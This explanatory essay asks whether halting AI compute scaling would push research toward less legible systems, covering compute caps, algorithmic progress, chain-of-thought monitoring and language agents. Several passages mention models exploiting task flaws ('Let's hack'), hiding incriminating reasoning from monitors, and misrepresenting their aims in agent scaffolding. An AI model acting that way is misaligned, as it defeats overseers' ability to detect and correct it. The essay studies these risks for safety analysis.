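# Whether halting AI scaling would push research toward less legible kinds of AI

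## What a compute limit restricts, and what makes an AI system legible

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of the most capable models have used far more of it over the past decade. Large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so governments can track them more easily than they can track ideas. Limiting compute is therefore an obvious way to try to slow or pause AI development. Some people who worry about advanced AI nonetheless oppose limits on compute. They expect that developers who could no longer scale up would turn to more efficient algorithms, new designs and other ways of training, and that the resulting systems would be harder to oversee than today's language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

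### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For a language model, the usual approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

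That formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Later stages have since grown, and developers have come to rely on methods that existing rules often don't count, such as extra training on reasoning problems and using one model to generate data for another. The effect of a compute limit therefore depends a good deal on which stages it counts.

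Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. In an early measurement, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. They also observed that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply each other.

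Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a rule limits every training run to 10²⁵ FLOP, and algorithms then improve until the same result takes a quarter of the compute. A run at the limit would then have an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would produce a model as capable as one that would have needed four times the limit with the old algorithms.

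The two factors may not be independent, though. Some methods help little, or even hurt, in small training runs and become useful only in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. It might save a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A cap at 10²⁰ FLOP would therefore deny developers most of the gain they could get under a cap at 10²⁵, and researchers might never notice that the method had promise.

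### Four things a pause might limit

A run cap limits the compute of any single training run. Existing laws use compute thresholds in a milder way. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the main ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate and reduce the dangers. A US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that such thresholds should be used to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that governments mostly use them this way. A run cap would instead prohibit training runs above the threshold. Developers could still do as many runs below it as they liked, including the small experiments in which researchers usually try out new methods.

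A total compute cap limits all the computing power developers hold, so it also restricts experiments. Export controls on chips are roughly similar. According to Caputo, a US rule from early 2025 limited most countries to importing 50,000 advanced chips a year unless the buyers met security requirements. A company under a total cap could still move chips from serving customers to research.

Another approach ignores inputs and stops developers at a measured level of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests building shared standards on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). In principle, developers could not use better algorithms to get around such a limit, because it applies however they reach that level, but it restricts only what the test measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities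 for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity does not depend on the training that comes after pretraining, so the limit could miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

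Finally, a pause could limit research itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) comes closest to proposing this. Companies would log all their computing work, sort it into categories such as serving customers and capabilities research, and shrink the capabilities share, in one illustration from 66% to 20%. Experiments to improve algorithms count toward that share, so the rule would cover work that a run cap does not restrict. Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define capabilities research precisely. Their method also works only through compute, so it would not limit theoretical work done without it.

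### How a language model reasons in text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes how they produce text. The model turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through the layers. It uses the last vector from the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, then outputs one of those tokens. The model adds that token to the input and repeats the process, which is called a forward pass.

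Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result that emerges in the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to go through the text at some point. The text a model writes on its way to an answer, its chain of thought, works rather like the paper a person uses for long division, where they write down digits they can't hold in their head and others can read them.

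The text gives overseers evidence partly because models need to write out some of their reasoning, and partly because they often write out reasoning they could have managed without. The words tend to keep their ordinary meanings because pretraining consists of predicting human writing. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which models wrote that they would exploit flaws in a task or manipulate data, in phrases like "Let's hack", and then did so. A monitor, usually a second AI model that reads the text along with the actions, can flag such passages and block the actions that follow.

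A chain of thought is incomplete evidence of a model's reasoning. A short computation fits inside one forward pass and leaves no trace in the text, and some harmful acts may need no more than that. Even on a hard task, a model might write down the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. The text can also mislead, because if developers reward chains of thought that look acceptable, they may change the text without changing the behaviour.

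*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility in a narrow sense (whether a reader can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text contains the steps that lead to the answer). Faithfulness is stricter, because it requires the text to reflect the computation behind it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For chain of thought, this means how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from the text and the actions together. A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor even if it is far from faithful.

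### Reinforcement learning and latent reasoning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding outcomes. Given a mathematics problem, a language model writes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that reached the correct answer, without showing it what steps to write. A reward that depends only on the answer does not directly encourage the model to make its reasoning look good, but it does not reward readable English either. Korbak and colleagues warn that much more training of this kind could make the reasoning text less readable. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train an agent from scratch in a game or simulation, without any human writing. Such an agent has no chain of thought to read. People who make arguments about compute limits do not always specify which of these uses they mean.

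In latent reasoning, the model feeds its last vector back in as input instead of turning it into a token, so that reasoning step is never written down. People often call this "neuralese". Its appeal is that a vector can carry far more information than a word. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes an experiment in which GPT-2, a small, old model, reached roughly the same performance with between a third and a tenth as many reasoning steps. Some designs fall in between, such as looped transformers, which send the same text through the same layers several times before writing anything. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) also raises concerns about latent communication, in which copies of a model pass each other vectors instead of messages.

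Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify the difference in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's computation into simple operations and count the operations in the longest chain between one readable point and the next. This count is the network's opaque serial depth. In an ordinary transformer, the count restarts at every written token, so the depth is on the order of L × (log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the size of the vectors. Doubling the length of the text barely changes the depth. They calculate a depth of at most 11,662 for the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models.

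In latent reasoning, nothing restarts the count, so *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps. If a network like that Gemma model reasoned in vectors for 1,000 steps, its opaque depth would be more than 11 million. Usefully, developers can calculate this version of the measure before training starts, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect how training later changes the text. A low figure means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them.

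### Readable, interpretable, alignable

People who call language models legible may mean that the models' written reasoning is readable, that researchers can interpret the numbers inside them, or that developers can easily align them, meaning get them to pursue the intended aims. A model can have some of these properties without the others.

Today's language models have fairly readable reasoning, but their internals remain mostly obscure. Korbak and colleagues call the progress in mechanistic interpretability (working out what a network computes from its internal numbers) promising, but think that reliable tools for overseeing AI agents will take further breakthroughs. A system without any chain of thought could still be legible if its latent vectors could be translated into words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat these vectors as unreadable in their calculation, but leave open whether existing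 translation techniques might work on them.

A system is legible if people or their tools can read why it acts as it does, whether from its text or from its internals. Evidence that a system is legible does not show that it is also easy to align. A model with bad aims may write them down in clear English, which helps overseers catch it but does not improve the aims. Legibility and alignment can even conflict. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that rewarding good reasoning steps as well as right answers would make models considerably better aligned, but the same training could make the text a less reliable guide to what drives the models.

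### The argument in four premises

The case against limiting compute on these grounds rests on four claims, and evidence of quite different kinds bears on each.

1. *A limit on scale moves effort to substitutes.* The relevant evidence includes what developers did when chips or some other resource ran short, and measurements of where past gains came from. Effort and payoff need separating here, since developers under a cap might work hard on algorithms and get little for it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations whose benefit grows with compute. If future gains are like that, a cap would weaken the substitutes too.

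2. *The substitutes are less legible than what scaling would have produced.* The comparison is with the larger models of an unpaused future, and those may be less legible than today's. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links lower perplexity, which is what more pretraining buys, to better reasoning without any written steps. The substitutes are also a mixed lot. Latent reasoning raises opaque depth enormously, whereas mixture-of-experts models probably have less of it than ordinary ones, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor. The most useful experiments change one ingredient at a time and compare systems of equal capability.

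3. *The shift would not have happened anyway, or not as soon.* Trends in an industry that nobody has paused are the natural test: the opaque depth of successive models, their results on monitoring tests, and the money that companies put into new designs. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are already weakening. Timing matters as much as direction, because a pause could still bring forward a change that was coming regardless. If latent reasoning would have taken over in four years and a pause brings it in two, the pause has cost two years of readable models.

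4. *The loss outweighs the benefit of added time.* Parts of this are measurable, such as how much more misbehaviour gets past a monitor that cannot see the chain of thought. Much of it is forecasting: how long a limit would delay dangerous capabilities once algorithmic progress has eaten into it, and whether researchers would use the delay to build tools that read a model's internals directly. Someone who accepts the other three premises in full could still favour a pause, if they expect enough from those extra years.

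## Why a limit on scale might speed up work on algorithms

The first premise is that a limit on scale moves effort to substitutes. This applies to AI an old idea in economics, that when something becomes scarce, people look for ways to use less of it. Economists who have studied the idea think it holds only under certain conditions, and it isn't obvious that AI development meets them.

### Scarcity and invention

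The economist John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that uses less of whatever has become expensive. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) reviews the historical cases usually cited. H. J. Habakkuk thought that the United States mechanised faster than Britain in the 19th century because it was short of workers. Robert Allen similarly argued that high wages in 18th-century Britain made it worth adopting the spinning jenny, a labour-saving machine for spinning cotton, which spread much more slowly in France and India, where wages were lower. Acemoglu's closest example to a compute limit is the Porter hypothesis, which holds that tighter environmental rules make companies innovate faster. Acemoglu considers its theoretical foundations unclear.

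A limit on scale can also discourage work on algorithms. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) separates a price effect, which encourages innovation aimed at scarce inputs, from a market size effect, which favours abundant ones. If chips are scarce, a method that saves chips is worth more per chip, but there are fewer chips to use it on. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one.

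In the 2010 paper, Acemoglu examines whether scarcity increases the total amount of innovation. His answer depends on how the new technology changes the marginal product of the scarce input, which is the extra output from one more unit of it. A machine that replaces spinners makes an extra spinner less useful, so a shortage of spinners encourages people to invent it. A tool that makes every spinner more productive makes an extra spinner more useful, and a shortage discourages people from inventing it because fewer workers would use it. Most of the growth models that economists use assume the second kind of technology, so in those models scarcity slows progress.

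The direction of innovation is easier to predict than the amount. In Acemoglu's framework, scarcity always shifts technology away from the scarce input, whether total innovation rises or falls. A cap on compute could therefore push researchers away from methods that benefit from scale, even if they made fewer advances overall. This matters for the argument about legibility because less research could still produce a different kind of AI.

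### Whether algorithms can replace compute

Better algorithms look like an obvious substitute for compute. By Acemoglu's test, however, the answer depends on what developers are trying to achieve.

If a developer with 100 units of compute finds a method that doubles its efficiency, it gains another 100 units of effective compute. Under a cap of 10 units, the same discovery would add only 10. If revenue rises in proportion to effective compute, the cap makes the discovery worth a tenth as much, and the developer has less reason to look for it. But suppose the developer needs to reach a fixed level of effective compute, perhaps to match a foreign rival. Without a cap, it could buy more chips. Under the cap, better algorithms may be the only way to get there, which makes them more valuable.

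An in-between case may be the most realistic. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) fit a straight line relating the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, to the logarithm of training compute. On that fit, a discovery that doubles efficiency adds the same number of points at any scale, so a developer who cared only about points would value it equally with or without the cap.

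All of this assumes that a good algorithm works equally well at every scale. The usual formula for that assumption is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. With T at 10 and A at 5, capability is 50. Raising A to 10 increases capability to 100, but raising A to 1,000 still gives 100. In this case, freezing compute would eventually stop progress, however hard researchers worked.

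*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence for scale-dependent innovation, which makes something between the two formulas plausible. But Cunningham and colleagues offer another reading of that evidence. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale *because* they were scaling up, which gave them little reason to look for methods suited to small runs. Developers short of compute would have had no reason to look for methods that needed enormous runs, and no way to test them. Under a long-lasting limit, then, developers might find algorithms that make increasingly good use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. This argument applies the idea of directed technical change to AI, and it is the best theoretical case for the first premise, though it remains a conjecture about what researchers would find.

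Researchers also need compute for experiments, so a second question is whether talented staff can make up for a shortage of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in that ratio for each 1% change in relative prices. An elasticity above 1 means compute and staff are substitutes, while one below 1 means they are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

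Whitfill and Wu's basic calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers a good replacement for compute. When they account for tests near the frontier needing more compute as the largest models grow, the estimate falls to −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments. Neither estimate is very reliable, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that conflicts with that assumption, in which about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

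The second calculation measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is roughly its research compute divided by the size of its largest runs. A run cap would stop those largest runs from growing, so companies that kept buying chips could run more near-frontier experiments every year. Algorithmic progress could then speed up, even though compute and researchers are complements. A total compute cap would remove this effect, because research compute would stop growing too.

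Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, expects researchers who are short of compute to run smaller experiments and abandon those that look unpromising earlier. Barnett also thinks it plausible that strict caps would shift work toward innovations that need less compute to develop and that suit systems trained with less compute. The paper's catalogue covers a period when leading labs had plenty of compute, so it can't show how large this shift would be.

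### Byrnes's case that a pause could backfire

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) doubts that large language models will lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. Byrnes argues that a pause on training ever larger models is probably good if transformative AI will be a language model or something close to one, maybe good if it will be a more distant relative, and probably counterproductive if it will be something else.

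If language models are not the route, researchers still have to discover the algorithms that are, and that discovery determines when transformative AI arrives. Byrnes thinks that with the right algorithms, the compute behind GPT-4 would be plenty, and perhaps far more than necessary, partly because a human brain seems to perform fewer operations per second than a single good graphics chip. If so, a cap at or above that level would not restrict the dangerous system. It would affect only how quickly researchers found the algorithms. Byrnes guesses that scaling and algorithmic work currently compete, so limiting scaling would speed up work on algorithms.

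In a June 2026 update, Byrnes stands by the argument but regrets the word "plateau". Chess engines keep getting stronger every couple of years, and nobody expects them to take over the world. Language models might also keep improving at many things while always remaining bad at some essential ones. This version is harder to test than the original, because impressive new results from language models count against it only if they fall in the areas where Byrnes expects permanent weakness. Byrnes also declines to argue publicly for the underlying view, partly for fear of helping someone build that other kind of AI. Readers therefore have to treat the "something else" branch as one possibility and assign it a probability.

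That still leaves the guess that a pause would speed up algorithmic work. There are considerations on both sides.

Reasons to expect faster progress on algorithms:

- Very large training runs may be a distraction. They use staff and chips that could go into finding new methods.
- It would cost less to reach the frontier, so a wider variety of researchers and companies could get there. They would also compete more narrowly on algorithms, since nobody could win a benchmark by scaling up further.

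Reasons to expect slower progress:

- AI coding and research assistants would be worse than they would have been without the pause.
- Researchers may be able to make some discoveries only by doing many training runs at the scale of GPT-4 or above.
- AI companies would make less profit and have less to reinvest in research.

The distraction point looks fairly weak if final training runs take only a tenth of a company's research compute, as in the OpenAI estimate. Moving that tenth to experiments would increase the compute available for them by about 11%. The saving would grow over time, though, if the runs that a cap prevents would have taken a bigger share.

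AI assistants matter much more to this argument than they did in 2023, when it was reasonable to group them with other programming tools. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, though the paper considers this very likely an overestimate. It also cites OpenAI's figure that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. A run cap would let companies keep the assistants they already have, and would deny them better ones only to the extent that those depend on larger runs. The loss of better assistants would therefore set research back less if the cap came late, when assistants could already do a lot of research, than if it came early.

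Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to more capable models. They think this is already happening at individual companies. A cap would weaken part of this loop. Companies could still earn money from existing models and find new uses for them, but they would no longer have to pay for ever larger runs. It is unclear whether they would have more or less to spend on algorithms, and this probably depends on how investors react.

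### Loopholes and newcomers

A limit has to define what it covers, and developers will probably work right up to the edge of that definition. Opponents of a pause predicted in 2023 that labs would get projects through on technicalities, for example by building a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. They thought this would distort research in ways that are hard to foresee. If the rule limits compute per training run, developers might split a large run into several under the limit, then combine the results. They might also look for ways to merge or extend existing models.

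Such loopholes are a good reason to expect developers to redirect their effort, but a weaker reason to expect them to move toward very different kinds of AI. A model assembled from several permitted runs may still be a language model that reasons in text, and the easiest loopholes to use are probably those closest to what developers already know how to do. A more radical change would require someone to invest in designs that the leading companies have neglected.

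Antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, thinks a pause would speed up work on algorithms. In the conversation published as *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), antra says that hardly anyone is researching new architectures and training methods on a commercial scale, because the market expects the frontier labs to get there first. The work doesn't need much compute, in antra's view, and is "mostly just uneconomical to try". Building huge data centres is one of several strategies, but it attracts nearly all the money because investors can see it working. Alternatives have too little capital, and antra thinks many talented people stay out of the race because they rightly assume they can't catch up, and that a pause would give them a believable chance of doing so.

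Antra estimates that this would still take billions of dollars and many megawatts of power, which is a lot for a startup but far less than the multi-gigawatt sites that leading companies are building. Antra adds that companies could hide facilities of that size, so some of the work would happen out of regulators' sight. One reader of the conversation guesses that authorities can track something like 100 times as much compute as they can't, but admits to not knowing enough about smuggling to judge.

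One commenter in the discussion questions why halting scaling would suddenly increase the return on efficiency. Companies already pursue efficiency to the extent that it pays, and they can do so while scaling up. The commenter also doubts that many talented people are waiting for an opening, since there are many other uses for their skills, including finding clever applications for existing AI.

The reply seems right for an established company with plenty of money. If a project was worth funding before the cap, it was probably already under way, and the cap may even have made it less valuable, as the example of the 10 units shows. The reply is less convincing when researchers or funds are limited and the company has to choose between projects, because closing off the best option then sends resources to the next best. It also doesn't fully answer antra's point about newcomers, who care about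 their position relative to the leaders. Today, if a small company discovers a better method, a large one can copy it and apply it with a hundred times the compute, an advantage that a run cap would remove.

But the newcomer also has less to gain, because its new method has to stay under the cap too. Investors would care how long the cap was going to last. If they expected it to end in two years, they would expect the large companies to still have their data centres and the newcomer to be at the same disadvantage as before. The effect that antra describes therefore seems strongest under a limit that looks permanent, applies to single runs, and doesn't restrict total compute. Cunningham and colleagues also tie their conjecture about small-scale algorithms to a *long-term* constraint.

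### How much faster would algorithms have to improve?

A simple calculation shows how much the shift would need to achieve. Suppose that training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 6x a year. These numbers are only illustrative. Suppose also that some dangerous capability takes 1,000 times as much effective compute as the best model has today. Since effective compute is the product of the two factors, it grows 24x a year, and the time to reach the goal is

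t = ln G / (ln c + r × ln a)

where G is the required increase (1,000), c is the yearly growth factor for compute, a is the yearly factor for algorithms, and r is the amount by which the cap speeds up or slows down algorithmic progress. Without a cap, r is 1. If compute stays frozen, c is 1 and ln c is zero.

| Scenario | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Years to 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
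| No cap | 4x | 6x | 2.2 |
| Compute frozen, algorithms as before | 1x | 6x | 3.9 |
| Compute frozen, algorithmic rate up 77% | 1x | 24x | 2.2 |
| Compute frozen, algorithmic rate halved | 1x | 2.4x | 7.7 |

The rates in the last two rows are logarithmic, so 77% is larger than it sounds. Algorithms would have to improve 24x a year instead of 6x to cancel out the cap entirely. Any smaller speedup leaves some delay. For instance, a pause that makes algorithmic research 30% faster still moves the date back from 2.2 years to about 3.

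The break-even value of r is 1 + ln c / ln a, so it is lower if algorithms were already improving quickly. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that include 3x a year for pretraining and 10x a year for the whole development process. The logarithmic rate would have to rise 126% at 3x to make up for frozen compute, but only 60% at 10x. Someone who thinks algorithms account for most recent progress should therefore expect a cap to delay progress less, and should find it more plausible that a burst of extra research could cancel the delay.

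The assumption of a steady algorithmic rate is the weakest part of this. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the same sum of compute growth and algorithmic growth, but they make the second term depend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much additional experimental compute speeds up the search. In the long run, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E. As a result, if a company's research and training compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks its AI agents can complete also grows half as fast.

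In this equation, it matters greatly whether a limit covers experiments. Under a run cap, experimental compute could keep growing 4x a year and algorithms could keep improving 6x a year, so the 1,000-fold gain would take the 3.9 years shown in the table. Under a total compute cap, experimental compute would stop growing and algorithmic progress would gradually slow. Starting from the example's rates, the same gain would then take about 19 years if λ is 0.5 and about 150 years if λ is 1.

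Those last figures are best read as an extreme case, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only bottleneck in research, which rules out progress from more or better researchers, whether human or AI. In an appendix they add human researchers, and algorithms then keep improving for as long as the workforce grows. They also check part of their framework against two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and find that the length of tasks the models can complete rises with training compute roughly as they expect. But each family uses the same algorithms throughout, so the check doesn't test the part that matters here, which is how much experiments contribute to better algorithms.

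### The overhang objection

Some people go further and argue that a pause would be worse than no pause. They worry about an overhang, unused potential that builds up during the pause and becomes available all at once. Chips would keep getting cheaper. If their price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, a given budget would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years. Algorithms would also improve, until a system that had been out of reach could be built within the limit. In the worked example, a cap set 100 times below the dangerous level would stop working after about 2.6 years at the old rate of algorithmic progress, or 5.1 years at half that rate.

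One version of the objection begins with job losses. The public forces a pause only when AI is causing mass unemployment, by which time AI is close to being able to take over AI research itself. Even a modest saving in compute would then be enough to defeat the limit. For this to count as a general argument against pausing, several things have to be true together:

1. Unemployment is by far the most likely trigger for a pause.
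2. AI that can cause unemployment on that scale is only a small step from automating AI research.
3. The pause lasts long enough for the stock of compute to grow a lot before algorithms break through.
4. It is also too short for safety researchers to make meaningful progress before that happens.

The first two are open to doubt. A frightening accident might cause a pause much earlier, and companies could perhaps automate many routine jobs with systems that are nowhere near able to do research. The last two are in tension, because people can also work on safety during the years in which chips and algorithms accumulate. Both can be true only if safety research is slow or depends on access to models more capable than the limit allows, which some opponents of a pause believe.

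The terms of the limit also affect how likely the third and fourth are. This objection applies most strongly to a limit set at a fixed number of FLOP. If algorithms improved 6x a year, a government would have to cut the limit sixfold every year to keep permitted effective compute constant. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 5 × 10²³ after three years. The lower cap would apply to more and more developers and become harder to enforce each year.

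Even someone who accepts all four assumptions has to compare the outcome of a pause with a world without one, where developers reach the same capability sooner and after less safety research. People who worry about an overhang usually reply that progress without a pause would at least be gradual, so people could learn from each model before the next arrived, whereas an overhang could release several steps' worth of progress at once.

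## Why language models are thought easier to align than the alternatives

The second premise is that if a pause sped up work on algorithms, researchers would build something harder to oversee than language models, rather than just find more efficient ways to build language models. It draws on a common view that language models are easier to align than the alternatives. Korbak and colleagues express this view cautiously, saying that because language models take in and act through human language, one might hope to understand them more easily than other approaches. The forum essay *How hard a problem is alignment* is more optimistic. Its author has become more hopeful over the last half-decade, mainly because of properties of language models, but still wants extra time if possible, so people can hold this view and favour a pause.

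### Agents made of readable parts

In 2023, some people worried that publishing information about what language models could do would attract investment and speed up AI progress, especially on language model agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that speeding up these agents would be roughly neutral for safety, and maybe good.

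The argument depends on how people built agents at the time. In AutoGPT, a popular example, an ordinary program gave GPT-4 a goal, asked it for the next step, carried out that step and reported the result back. Each request to the model was a task that a person could understand, and plain text connected one request to the next. Christiano expects several benefits from this:

- The model chooses steps that a person would rate highly, given the goal. Nobody has to turn the goal into a score, so there is no score to exploit.
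- A well-designed agent can reach a given level of capability with a weaker model. Christiano thinks deception becomes more likely as developers train larger and more complex systems end to end, meaning as a single unit judged on its results. Small models joined by interfaces that people designed should be safer.
- Overseers can see more easily what the whole system is doing, and they have more places to intervene.

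Christiano compares these agents with larger language models and concludes that, at a fixed level of capability, relying more on agents is safer. A run cap prevents larger models but leaves developers free to improve agents, so on this reasoning it could push them toward the safer option. Christiano also considers the possibility that existing models could already transform the world if someone designed the right agent, in which case the priority would be to notice this and slow down progress past GPT-4. The second premise therefore fails for at least one substitute, building better agents around existing models.

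Christiano also estimates roughly whether speeding up agents would be beneficial overall. If better agents speed up AI by one day now, they might slow it by half a day later, because developers will already have made the easy improvements. A day later on might be worth twice as much as a day now, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study. The two effects would then cancel out (0.5 × 2 = 1), and any safety advantage of agents would make speeding them up beneficial. Christiano would hesitate to do so on purpose, and thinks the half-day could reasonably be anything from 0 to 0.9 days, so the calculation could easily come out either way.

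A related argument from the same year is that an agent's goals and plans are easier to oversee when they come from scaffolding, the program around the model, than when they come from training. With scaffolding, someone writes the goal down in words and the agent passes its subgoals between parts of the system in words, so overseers can read and change them. Training the model to succeed at long tasks may instead select for goals that nobody wrote down. Combining the two approaches is risky because a model with its own aims might misrepresent them in the text that the scaffolding passes around.

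People who favoured scaffolding therefore suggested that developers could train models to give truthful and helpful answers, but should avoid training them to achieve results in the outside world. They also warned that this kind of transparency seems peculiar to language models, and that whatever succeeds them may not have it.

One difficulty is Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using lots of compute keep overtaking methods that rely on human design. If that holds for agents, end-to-end training will eventually replace readable scaffolding. Defenders of scaffolding reply that developers can also use compute to search for better readable designs, and can translate any more efficient language that an agent's parts develop. But if Sutton is right, a limit on compute should help human-designed scaffolding stay competitive for longer, contrary to the second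 premise.

### Goals and beliefs stored as sentences

Also in 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the most detailed case for language agents. They describe an agent as a language model plus files that list its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each had a written backstory and a growing list of memories. A program picked out the important memories and gave them to the language model, which wrote a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes.

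Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design helps with three alignment problems, two of which are rewarding the wrong thing and learning the wrong goal from a good reward. In an example of the first, researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick, so it learned to turn the brick upside down. A language agent could take the instruction in English and use common sense to interpret it. In an example of the second, an agent rewarded for opening chests with keys learned to collect keys even when it had more than enough. A language model already understands what keys are for.

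The third problem is legibility. People understand each other by talking about beliefs and desires, even though the neurons in their brains remain obscure. An overseer could similarly understand an agent by reading the beliefs and desires recorded in its files, even though the language model inside it remains obscure.

The estimate of how much this matters starts with philosopher Joe Carlsmith's calculation of the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly what people can. The calculation multiplies four probabilities, each of which assumes that the claims before it are true.

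| Claim | Carlsmith | Language agents, large effect | Language agents, modest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet situations in which they seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overall probability | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

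The two results for language agents differ by a factor of almost 40 only because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini turn phrases like "very substantially" into numbers in two different ways. The table is most useful for showing how much could be at stake. On the modest version, a pause that led the world to abandon language agents might raise the risk from about 2% to 10%, so it would need large benefits to offset the increase.

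They concede that language agents may be poor at tasks that require practice and experimentation. If systems trained by reinforcement learning do better at these tasks, companies will have a reason to invest in those systems.

### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Byrnes is worried about brain-like AGI, a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. In two 2025 essays, *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes classes it as a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns how the world works, uses that knowledge to predict where its plans would lead, and picks the plans with the highest predicted reward. Byrnes thinks it would have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and video games by playing them, than with a language model.

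Byrnes infers from the human brain that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that scientists haven't yet discovered, and that an AI using it could learn a new job for itself, much as a person does. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with that same design have invented farming, computers and rockets.

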